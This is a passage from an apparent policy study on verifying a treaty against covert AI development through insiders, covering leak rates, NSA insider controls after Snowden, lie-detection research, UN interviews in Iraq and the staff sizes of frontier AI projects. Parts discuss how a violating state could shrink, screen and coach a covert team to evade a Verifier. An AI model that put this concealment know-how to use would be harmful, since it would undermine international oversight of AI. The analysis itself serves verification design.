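A knowing insider in a covert AI project resembles a Los Alamos physicist more than an average clearance holder. Everyone counted in N knows the one secret that matters, which a foreign government badly wants. The insider may also have a moral reason to disclose it and an offer of asylum, whereas most clearance holders keep lawful secrets that do not trouble them. However, a careful violator would screen its staff better than the Manhattan Project did. A range of 100 to 1,000 per million is still a more sensible starting point than 1 per million, although it is based on only five people.

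### What changed after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance who administered NSA computers in Hawaii. He took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time, said no red flags had gone up, Rappler reported.

Others later argued that there had been warning signs. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) describes Snowden as a disgruntled employee who often clashed with managers and received a reprimand two weeks before he began downloading files illegally. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the findings dishonest, according to IBTimes UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. Even if the committee is right, quarrels with managers are so common that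 treating them as a warning sign would flag many loyal employees too.

The NSA responded with 40 security measures. The best known, a two-person rule, let an administrator open or move important data only with a second administrator present. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a news report in which Alexander warned that extending the rule to some 15,000 sites would take time. ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported that he also planned to eliminate about 90% of the agency's system administrators, largely through automation.

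In 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The Inspector General examined seven of the most important and reported in August 2016 that only two were fully effective. The agency had partly introduced two-person access to its data centres and stronger login checks for administrators, but it had not fully installed technology to monitor people with special access or effectively reduced their number. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Two years later the NSA's own inspector general found that plans for multi-person access were still unfinished, according to a news article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

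The NSA struggled for five years despite its money and expertise, so other large organisations would probably struggle too. But much of the difficulty came from scale. A team of 30 in one building has only that building to secure and few accounts to monitor.

The two-person rule also protects files better than it keeps people quiet. It would make it harder for an engineer to copy a model or a training log, but the engineer could still tell the Verifier where a hidden data centre is. Its main effect on verification would be to leave the Verifier with more reports unsupported by documents. This matters most for prohibited research, which leaves little other evidence for inspectors to find.

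### What each measure costs

A standard government vetting check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers. US investigators examine criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and sometimes give a polygraph test. Demand can also exceed what investigators can handle. Aftergood (2018) noted in *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* that the backlog of cases kept growing in 2016 even though the number of Americans with clearances was falling. A violator that vets new recruits could spend longer on the checks than on the training run. It could avoid the delay by using people who already have clearances, but few of them may be leading AI researchers.

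*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how AI developers could protect their research methods, treats compartmentalisation as the central principle. It defines five levels of protection, with compartmentalisation becoming stricter from the second level upwards. The two highest levels may require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

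Tight security reduces productivity. A developer can lock a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but research ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so protecting them means restricting much more of what staff do each day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such measures to reshape how an organisation works, and think that some may be impossible without government help. The experts they consulted still rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker they considered.

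Travel limits make it harder to meet a foreign contact. In Herbig's data, about half of the known places where people passed secrets in the early Cold War were abroad, compared with about 30% for people who began spying later. Keeping staff at home would have prevented many of these meetings, though some recent spies made contact over the internet. Researchers who cannot travel also miss conferences and may find it harder to follow work elsewhere.

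Penalties deter only people who expect to be identified, and identification is more likely in a small team. Courts gave life sentences to 21 of the people on Herbig's list. The list cannot show how many others kept quiet because they feared the same sentence.

Continuous monitoring looks for unusual behaviour, such as large downloads or access to files that a job does not require. Anne Neuberger, who was the NSA's chief risk officer after the Snowden leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise trusted insiders as possible threats. Most alarms will concern innocent people. If monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of loyal staff each year, a system covering 4.2 million people would produce about 42,000 false alarms a year. A team of 30 would produce about one every three years, which its security officers could investigate thoroughly.

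The people who monitor a team may become knowing insiders too. If a team of 30 needs ten security and computer staff who learn what it is doing, then at a disclosure rate of 0.001 per person per year, the chance of a disclosure over three years rises from 8.6% to 11.3%. Monitoring would have to lower everyone's disclosure rate by a quarter to offset the extra people. Guards who know only that a building is secret add much less risk than an administrator who can read secret files, as Snowden could.

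Families can add to N too. Of the 62 people in Herbig's list who had no clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, transcribed notes that her husband brought home from the State Department, and the couple spied for Cuba for 30 years. A violator can vet spouses, but rejecting engineers over their spouses' politics shrinks the pool further.

Strict controls may also create the grievances that vetting is meant to screen out. Sella Nevo, who led an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights, acknowledged to AI Frontiers that most staff would dislike the isolation required at the highest security level. Herbig's figures do not separate anger about security rules from other workplace complaints, so they cannot show whether tighter control eventually produces more informants than it prevents.

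### Why a small project can be choosier

Most of these burdens are lighter for a small team. Nevo also said that the strictest controls need to apply only to the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models. A government could therefore accept slow, isolated work from a few people while everyone else worked normally.

The greatest advantage is in selection. Suppose a country has 1,000 people with the right skills, and 20 of them would each have a 5% chance per year of disclosing a violation. The other 980 would never talk. A screening process rejects 18 of the 20, but also half of the loyal candidates. That leaves 492 people, only two of whom are a risk.

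A project that needs 30 people can choose them all from this group, which lowers its chance of a disclosure over three years from 8.2% without screening to 1.7%. A project that needs 800 has to include at least 308 of the people it rejected, so its chance falls only from 91% to about 86%. Screening therefore helps the small project much more, although the test is equally accurate for both.

These numbers are based on the assumption that screening can spot nine in ten of the people who would later talk, which is optimistic given how many spies developed a motive after they were hired. They are also based on the assumption that any 30 of the 1,000 would do. If a project needs one of the few specialists who can defeat a particular monitoring device, it may have to choose between a doubtful candidate and none. Wartime Los Alamos faced that choice and accepted Fuchs and Hall. The scarcity of specialists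 also helps the Verifier because a violator may have to rely on one who already trusts the Verifier.

### Tracing leaks at OpenAI

AI companies have started to use their own products to watch staff. In February 2026 The Information published Palazzolo's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, which is based on one unnamed source. When a news article reveals internal information, OpenAI's security staff give the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It lists the files or channels that contained the information and who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

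In a small covert project, such a tool could quickly narrow the suspects to a few people. It could also do work that would otherwise require human investigators, so monitoring the staff would add fewer people to N.

But the method starts from a published text. If an informant reports confidentially to a Verifier, the software has nothing to match until the Verifier reveals what it knows, for example by asking about a specific building. The Verifier could make tracing harder by asking only about facts that many people knew, or by waiting until it had a second source for the same information. Waiting could take months, though, and a Verifier trying to stop a training run may not have that long.

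## Interviews and lie detection: experiments and field experience

Interviews can fail to expose a covert project because an insider who knows about it lies convincingly to the Verifier, or because that insider never appears and everyone interviewed truthfully denies knowing about it. Psychologists have studied the first problem for decades, mostly with volunteers who had little to lose. United Nations (UN) inspectors in Iraq faced both problems, and better lie detection would not have solved the second.

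### Judging whether someone is lying

In a typical experiment, some volunteers lie, others tell the truth, and a separate group judges whom to believe. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because they tended to believe people, they recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

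A Verifier would learn almost nothing from judgements this weak. Suppose the Verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an engineer is hiding a violation. The Verifier should raise that estimate only to 11.8% if an interviewer of average skill thinks the engineer is lying, and lower it only to 8.8% if the interviewer believes the engineer.

In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, auditors and similar experts showed no clear difference in accuracy from other people assessing the same statements. Watching for nervous behaviour helped little. People who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed tended to look less honest, whether or not they were lying. A truthful engineer who fears punishment for a careless answer may therefore seem dishonest.

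Most of these judges could not question the speaker. The British Psychological Society reports that the psychologist Timothy Levine and his colleagues consider this unrealistic, because real interrogators ask questions designed to draw out the truth. In one of their tests, 33 students took a quiz for cash prizes and could look at the answers while the researcher was out of the room. Only four cheated, so an interviewer who believed every student would have been right 88% of the time without catching any of the cheaters.

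The share of liars in an experiment can therefore make overall accuracy misleading. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's results because researchers usually make half of the statements lies. If only a tenth were lies, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time without being any better at spotting lies.

### Questions that liars have not prepared for

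Interviewers detect lies better when they ask about things that liars did not think to rehearse. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately questioned the members of pairs who had either eaten lunch together at a restaurant or invented the lunch. The interviewer began with predictable questions, then asked where things were and in what order events had happened, and had each person draw the restaurant's layout. Liars' answers matched their partners' less well than truth tellers' did, but only on the unexpected questions. Comparing those answers correctly classified up to 80% of the participants, and the drawings were especially useful.

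A Verifier could adapt this method to a declared AI project. Two engineers who falsely claim to have trained a weather model together may have agreed on its purpose, cost and dates, but are less likely to have agreed on where their colleagues sat or which fault first interrupted the training run. Questions about planning may also help. In a study described in *Interview Tactics*, a guide from the British security research centre CREST, liars gave more detail than truth tellers about outcomes but less about the process that led to them.

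Consistency between colleagues' accounts is a poor test of honesty by itself. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, explain that liars try to repeat an agreed story, while truthful people reconstruct events from memory and so add, lose and change details. Groups that plan a lie are often as consistent as honest groups, and sometimes more so. A Verifier who treated every discrepancy as a lie would therefore accuse many honest teams. In the studies reviewed, adults who judged groups mainly by consistency were right 52.5–70% of the time. When interviewers asked unexpected questions, accuracy was roughly 60–100%.

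When interviewed together, honest groups question and correct one another and finish each other's sentences, while lying groups do so less because they have no shared experience to recall. Vernham and colleagues suggest that groups who have prepared for separate interviews may be unprepared for a joint one. But a joint interview would discourage an insider who wanted to talk, because colleagues would be listening, so the Verifier would need private interviews as well.

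Unexpected questions also conflict with the proposal by Baker and colleagues to protect secrets by limiting interviews to a narrow, agreed scope. If the Prover sees the exact questions beforehand, it can rehearse its staff on them, and the advantage of surprise is lost. A workable compromise would be to agree on subjects, such as the timing of training runs or the layout of a site, and let the Verifier choose the questions within them. An official could still stop a question outside the agreed subjects.

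### Holding back what the Verifier knows

An interviewer who already has evidence can gain much more by withholding it at first. Truthful people usually volunteer where they were and what they did, while liars tend to avoid or deny anything incriminating. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of an interviewer who asks about a suspect's movements without mentioning camera footage from a shopping centre. A guilty suspect may deny having been there, then admit it and offer an innocent explanation after realising that footage might exist.

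Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested this technique with 82 police trainees, some of whom had learned to use the evidence strategically. Each trainee questioned a mock suspect. The trained interviewers were right about whether the suspect was lying 85.4% of the time, and the untrained ones 56.1%. Liars questioned by trained interviewers contradicted the evidence more often, which gave the interviewers a better cue than demeanour.

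If judgements were 85% accurate for both liars and truthful people, a judgement that someone is lying would raise the Verifier's suspicion from 10% to 39%. But the 85% figure is uncertain. If half of the trainees received the training, it represents 35 correct judgements out of 41, and random variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* cautions that researchers should replicate extremely high accuracy rates before giving strong advice to practitioners.

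The order in which the interviewer reveals evidence also matters. *Verbal Lie Detection* recommends moving in steps from a vague statement with a weak source to a precise one with a strong source. In an AI case, the Verifier might first say it had heard that a researcher sometimes worked away from the declared office, then name the town, and finally produce a record of the researcher entering a specific building. Each step gives a liar another chance to contradict the record or change the story.

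*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* judges this the most promising method that relies on human interviewers, but notes that it requires reliable, independent information and suits intensive work on a few suspects. A small vetted team is suited to such work once the Verifier knows who belongs to it. The information requirement is harder to meet, because a Verifier with no lead has nothing to withhold. Interviews therefore depend partly on other sources of evidence, such as the import records that inspectors used in Iraq.

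Presenting false evidence in an interview can do more harm than good. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* cites research linking fabricated evidence to false confessions by innocent suspects and to fewer confessions by guilty ones, who may know that the evidence is wrong. An insider confronted with an invented report like Curveball's would learn that the Verifier had been misled. Showing an insider accurate evidence can also reveal its source.

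### Why trained staff are harder to question than students

Many liars in laboratory studies are students whom a researcher has told to lie. They prepare briefly, risk little and know the interview will soon end. Members of a covert project could prepare for months, expect several interviews and face prison if caught. *An evaluation of cognitive lie detection training* notes that liars consistently prepare for interviews they expect, and that planning makes lying easier. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges were also worse at telling lies from truths when the lies were prepared.

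Selection for loyalty may matter more than rehearsal. Bond and DePaulo argue that people expect liars to look guilty and anxious, but liars usually justify their lies and feel little shame. A team chosen because its members regard the violation as patriotic would find it especially easy to justify lying. Its members might fear exposure, but honest colleagues might also be afraid.

A real cover story is also harder to maintain than a story about lunch. It has to fit years of travel, purchases, emails and work records, and new staff have to learn it. A group of thirty people contains 435 pairs, and any two people could contradict each other. Vernham and colleagues found only 20 published studies of verbal deception in groups, and none of them questioned groups of more than four. They expect larger groups to find it harder to stay consistent, but nobody had tested this. Nor had anyone studied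 how an interviewer can work out who in a group knows what, which is what a Verifier facing compartmentalisation would most need to learn.

### The polygraph and ten spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. A US National Research Council committee reviewed 57 studies in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and found that the test could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. This finding applied only to questions about specific incidents, asked of people untrained in beating the test. The committee thought accuracy was almost certainly lower when an agency screened all its staff with general questions, such as whether they had ever revealed secrets.

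The committee used an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, to illustrate the difficulty. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports. At that level, if one spy and one loyal employee take the test, the spy gets the more suspicious result 90% of the time. An agency can set the test either to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

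| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first setting, 200 loyal employees fail the test for every spy it catches. Loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, so wrongly failing 16% of them produces far more failures than catching 80% of the spies. At the second setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. The US Energy Department later reduced its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the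 Department of Energy*.

A Verifier would have better odds if it already knew where to look. Suppose 30 of the 500 staff at a declared data centre know about a violation, and the Verifier uses the more sensitive setting. About 24 of the 30 would fail, along with about 75 of the other 470, so nearly a quarter of those who failed would be knowing insiders. If the site were complying with the agreement, about 80 people would fail. The Verifier could treat the difference between 99 failures and 80 as evidence of a violation only if it knew the error rate precisely. If 20% of honest staff at this site failed instead of 16%, there would be about 100 failures even if the site were complying.

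Fear could easily cause a difference of that size. The committee notes that truthful people may react as examiners expect liars to if they belong to stigmatised groups or if others already believe they are guilty. It also warns that a major adversary has the motive and resources to train people in countermeasures. Staff who do not know what their work is for would pass by telling the truth.

The polygraph can still produce admissions from people who believe it works. Scher points out that the CIA and NSA require it for all staff, and suggests that even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. But the committee compares this use with medical screening, where doctors can follow a doubtful result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the Verifier would have to look for physical evidence.

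### Remote sensors and AI lie detectors

In 2008 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed methods of detecting deception and hostile intent. The government withheld the report until 2021, when *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021) summarised it. The panel considered heat-sensing cameras, radar, eye tracking and lasers that measure heartbeat from a distance. It judged that none were mature and most were unproven for detecting lies. It was especially scornful of voice stress analysis, remarking that a cardboard box covered in foil would be a cheaper way to make people think they faced a working lie detector.

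JASON also concluded that neither technology nor interviews could reliably detect a person's intentions, even when interviewer and interviewee shared a culture. Cultural differences made the task harder. International inspectors would often have to question people through interpreters and could easily misread a polite evasion or a formal manner, so they have another reason to compare statements with records.

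AI systems can analyse people's words, appearance and voice, but the available results are discouraging. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* describes 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model released in 2024, judged whether people were lying. Its best accuracy was 57.5%, on statements about feelings towards friends, 71.7% of which it classified as truthful. In interviews about cheating, it classified more than three-quarters of the interviewees as lying.

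The model did worst on interviews where people are right more than 70% of the time. It scored below chance, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars matched real life. As in the polygraph example, this is because a detector that accuses nearly everyone will usually be wrong if few people cheated. A Verifier using such a system would make many false accusations against a compliant Prover.

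The studies are weak evidence about AI lie detection in general, because much stronger models have since replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash. A system that could compare an engineer's answers with thousands of pages of logs might also find contradictions that no human interviewer would notice. This task differs from judging honesty from a short recording, and its success would depend on the logs being genuine.

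### The treaty right to an interview

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a limited right to interview facility staff. Its Verification Annex allows them to ask questions to establish relevant facts, but representatives of the inspected state are present, and the state can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team submits the question in writing for a reply. Inspectors can record a refusal in their report.

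These rules work for checking how a declared chemical plant operates, because the staff are mostly explaining facts that inspectors can check against equipment and documents. They offer little to an insider who wants to expose a violation, because a government representative is listening. Written questions also give officials time to agree on an answer. If an AI agreement copied these rules, inspectors could not ask unexpected questions and insiders could not speak to them privately.

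### UN interviews in Iraq

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors in Iraq much stronger powers. It entitled the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, to interview anyone they wished in private, without Iraqi observers, at a place of their choice. It also allowed them to take interviewees and their families abroad.

Iraq first had to identify the people who had worked on its past weapons programmes. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had supplied about 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, later adding about 80. UNSCOM had interviewed or learned of more than 3,500 people. Blix could tell that the list was incomplete only because he had records from earlier inspections. A Verifier new to an AI project would have no such records unless it had already collected publications, employment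 data and the names of former staff.

Private interviews were difficult to arrange. UNMOVIC had by then asked 11 people in Baghdad, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of the Iraqi agency that dealt with inspectors. Blix suggested they might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. Iraq promised to encourage people to accept private interviews. By 7 March, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week.

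Official minders were only one source of pressure on interviewees in Iraq. Some interviewees wanted to tape the interview, and the authorities could demand to hear the recording afterwards. A private room offered limited safety, because the government knew the meeting had taken place and the interviewee had to go home afterwards. Blix told the Security Council that it was hard to rule out undue influence anywhere inside Iraq.

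Interviews abroad might have helped, but Blix was reluctant to pressure people into leaving. "We are not serving as a defection agency", he said in December 2002. On 7 March he announced that UNMOVIC would soon request interviews outside the country. The inspectors withdrew 11 days later, as war approached, without conducting any. Hussein Kamel had shown in 1995 that a senior insider could speak more freely abroad, but he had arranged his own escape.

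Iraq had already destroyed its banned weapons when people refused private interviews. The refusals looked suspicious at the time, but many of these people may have had no weapons to reveal and simply feared their own government.

UNMOVIC's experience in Iraq weakens the idea that an employee's refusal to be interviewed should count strongly against a Prover. By 7 March, about 74% of the people it had asked had not accepted its terms, although Iraq did not have the suspected stockpiles. Even if everyone in a violating country refused, one person's refusal would raise a 10% suspicion of a violation only to about 13%. A government's refusal to let inspectors request interviews would be more serious, because the government could not blame an employee's fear.

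### Designing interviews for a small team

The first safeguard is to let the Verifier choose whom to question. Suppose 30 of 500 people at a declared data centre know about a violation. A Prover that selects the interviewees can leave out all 30. If the Verifier selects 50 people at random, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of the 30. But if each interviewee who knows about the violation has only a 10% chance of revealing something the Verifier can confirm, the interviews have a 26% chance of exposing it.

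Repeated interviews can make a small team's violation more likely to be exposed. If the Verifier questioned all 30 insiders once a year, and each interview had an independent 1% chance of exposing the violation, the chance of exposure over three years would be about 60%. Voluntary disclosure at a rate of 0.001 per person per year gives only an 8.6% chance over the same period. But repeated interviews also help the team learn which questions to expect, and everyone may rely on the same false story. The Verifier would need to vary its questions and avoid revealing which answers had caused concern.

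The Prover might instead send impostors or people who know only the official story. Photographs and employment records can establish who someone is, and practical questions can test whether that person does the claimed job. For example, a network engineer should be able to explain how the cluster's machines connect and what happened during a recent failure. Some honest staff will do badly because they changed roles or have poor memories, so interviewers should follow up a weak answer with more questions before accusing anyone.

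Neutral sites make it easier to speak privately. Staff at declared sites could be interviewed during routine visits to the Verifier's own building. Baker and colleagues also suggest a national verification office that employs citizens of third countries as interviewers, which might reassure a Prover that fears espionage. Scher instead raises the possibility that the researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This oversight would silence an insider if officials could hear the answers, but they could instead watch through a window or review the agreed subjects beforehand.

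Protecting interviewees' families is harder. Resolution 1441 allowed relatives to travel, but some will usually stay behind, within the government's reach. Moving one family abroad for an interview would also identify the interviewee as important. An agreement could make such trips routine for a random selection of senior staff, so that travel alone would reveal little. But even a compliant Prover would probably resist sending dozens of researchers and their families to a place where a rival could recruit them.

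Comparing interview answers with declarations is likely to be the most useful safeguard, because it relies least on judging demeanour. For example, if the Prover declared that a cluster trained one model for three months, the Verifier could interview the people who ran it separately, asking when the work stopped for repairs, which team used the chips next and how long the final tests took, and then check their answers against power records and computer logs. For declared organisations, Scher suggests regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no prohibited research is under way. These statements would give interviewers specific claims to test.

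None of these safeguards lets the Verifier question a team at an undeclared site. Like the regular visits, interviews could reach only people at the edges of such a project. If those people know nothing about it, that is only weak evidence that the project does not exist.

### The case against better lie detectors

A reliable lie detector would solve part of this problem. The Verifier could ask senior officials whether they had approved a covert project, and a government could not easily leave its own leaders off the list. Scher proposes using lie detection on officials who are likely to know about such a project, as well as on researchers. Leaders could deliberately stay uninformed, but it is hard to run a project that needs chips, money and security clearances without anyone in authority knowing.

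But governments could also abuse the technology, as Baker and colleagues fear. A government could use it to find dissidents, journalists' sources or members of a banned religion, or to question staff about meetings with the Verifier. If one member of a 30-person team had reported a violation and everyone then took a test as accurate as the more sensitive setting in the polygraph example, the test would have an 80% chance of flagging the informant. It would also flag about five loyal colleagues, and a ruthless government might punish everyone flagged.

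The Prover can also question its staff far more often than the Verifier can. Better lie detection could therefore make whistleblowing more dangerous and lower the disclosure rate, even as it made interviews more revealing. For a hidden team that the Verifier never meets, only the effect on whistleblowing would apply.

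## How many people a covert AI project needs

The number of people who could expose a covert AI project depends on what the project has to hide. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about three types of violation, but give no headcounts. The table summarises their list and adds, in the last column, a judgement about which employees could do their jobs without understanding the purpose of the work.

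| Group | False declaration | Hidden use of a known data centre | Hidden data centre | Could work without understanding the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, if each sees only one part |
| Officials and managers who order or coordinate the violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Specialists who defeat technical checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
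| Staff who run the computing cluster | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Builders, guards and maintenance staff | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Usually |
| Chip, energy and equipment suppliers | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Usually |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Often |

### Who would know about each type of violation

A false declaration probably involves the fewest people. The Prover reports a training run but lies about, for example, where the model came from or how it performed in a safety test. Data centre staff see the activity they expect. The insiders who know are the managers who approved the lie, anyone who disguised the work, and the engineers whose knowledge contradicts the declaration.

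If the Prover secretly uses part of a declared data centre, the people who allocate its chips and engineers on lawful projects may also notice. Baker and colleagues count anyone who works on a permitted activity that the Prover alters to hide the prohibited one. For example, if the Prover exaggerates how many chips a weather model used, the engineers who trained it know the true number.

A hidden data centre adds builders, suppliers and office staff, most of whom don't need to know what the chips will do. An electrician may believe that the building belongs to a bank. But if an agreement requires governments to declare every large cluster, the address of an undeclared one is evidence of a violation. The electrician is therefore an insider who has evidence but little reason to contact the Verifier.

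Builders and suppliers who know only the site can matter even if they rarely speak. Suppose 40 people understand the project and each has a disclosure rate of 0.001 per year, while 600 builders and suppliers disclose at a tenth of that rate. The chance of at least one disclosure over three years would be 11% from the 40 alone and 26% with the other 600 included. Builders also know about the site before any training starts, so a report from one of them could arrive early enough to prevent the violation.

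Making a data centre harder to find can require more people. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. Satellites would miss it, but building it might require one of the few companies that have built one before. Underground construction is less unusual but would still probably cost more and need more accomplices than ordinary construction. A violator could also spread the computing across a very large number of small sites, but each site would need someone to look after it.

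A covert project would need more specialists to defeat technical checks. Deceiving the Verifier's software would probably take AI engineers, perhaps including some who understand how programs control the chips directly. Tampering with hardware would probably take security researchers. An academic told Baker and colleagues that Europe has at least 200 serious ones, besides the 100 to 200 in the United States, and that East Asia has significant research groups.

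Changing a chip's design at the factory is harder to confine to a few people. An interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience said that many employees would normally learn of such a change, because software enforces an approval process, several people have to sign off, and the factory tests its chips for anomalies. A violator who changes chips to avoid one verification layer could therefore create more potential informants for another.

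### What published team sizes show

AI developers often list a model's contributors. Baker and colleagues counted the names for GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first Gemini models, and the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* give figures for several others.

| Model | Developer | Released | People listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 287 |
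| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 1,254 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google DeepMind | 2024 | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 529 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 168 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 470 |

The counts are not directly comparable because developers have different rules for whom to include. The developers labeled 30% of the people listed for GPT-4 as core contributors, and 57% of those listed for Gemini. The GPT-4 count omits staff at Microsoft, which helped design and manage the infrastructure. Counts can vary even for the same model. The draft treaty's notes give 559 authors for Llama 3, not 529.

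The lists probably underestimate N for a hidden data centre, since they are likely to leave out builders, suppliers and many maintenance staff. They may overestimate N for other violations, because some contributors did only a small part of the work and others may have worked on features that a secret project could do without, such as support for many languages. A violator that starts from an existing model can also skip much of the work.

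The three Chinese teams are the most useful comparison for a violator trying to stay small. Each listed fewer than 200 people, far below the totals for Gemini, but the smallest was still more than five times as large as the 30-person team in the earlier examples. A shorter period of secrecy can make up for a larger team, though. A team of 168 keeping a secret for six months accumulates 84 person-years of knowledge, slightly less than 30 people accumulate in three years.

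Even fewer people could lead such a project. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said in a 2025 interview cited in the draft treaty's notes that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the huge computing budget that a frontier model requires. This figure describes the available talent, not the size of a team, since a project would need only some of these people, plus others to support them. A violator may therefore need few leading experts but have few to choose from, which limits how strictly it can select for loyalty.

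All these lists date from 2025 or earlier, before AI systems took over much of the contributors' work. A team building a comparable model today could be smaller.

### Research can need far fewer people than a large training run

The smallest covert projects would do research without training a large model. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in the main stage of training. Scher's estimate that about half of these innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide comes from this study. Barnett co-wrote the draft treaty and works with Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.

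Barnett read the paper that introduced each innovation, then estimated how many calculations its experiments took in total and how fast the hardware was. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, came from experiments on a single machine whose eight older chips had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed could repeat all those calculations in about three hours. The original paper had eight authors.

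Other innovations required larger clusters. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, took about 50 H100-equivalents to develop but almost no total computation, because its developers could test it briefly without training a whole model. This was true of nine of the 36 innovations.

The study counts only published experiments, so it omits researchers' failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that an idea held up in larger models. It also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and improvements made after the main stage of training. A typical innovation therefore takes more computing than the published figures show. A determined team could still need less than those figures, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly.

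Small experiments can also mislead. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and research by Gundlach and colleagues that found the benefits of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. A covert team could find promising ideas with one server but would need much more hardware to learn which of them work at the frontier. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of computing power slows this research.

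Computing requirements are also rising. Barnett found that the computation used by innovations that needed a significant amount of it grew about 2.5-fold each year, while hardware capacity roughly doubled. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s. A project of that size would need cluster staff, suppliers and space for the equipment, whereas a few researchers could look after eight chips themselves.

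Insider-based verification is therefore much weaker against prohibited research than against prohibited training. If the disclosure rate were 0.001 per person per year, a secret three-year project with four researchers would have only a 1.2% chance of being disclosed. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be 11%. The draft treaty's notes support a similar conclusion, though without a calculation. According to the notes, intelligence agencies would probably notice large efforts, but work on an alternative approach to AI might involve a few people with ordinary hardware.

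The Verifier would get another chance to detect the project if the researchers tried to use their results at scale. Scher expects that covert groups would want to train models in large monitored data centres, because most computing capacity would be there. He proposes reviewing the code for every training run above a certain size for unfamiliar methods. This review would not depend on an informant, but if it found such a method, the Verifier could ask the engineers where it came from.

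### How much AI research AI systems can do

Automation could reduce the number of people a large AI project needs. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest of six levels on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. At this level, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

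More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. The index is a prototype, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

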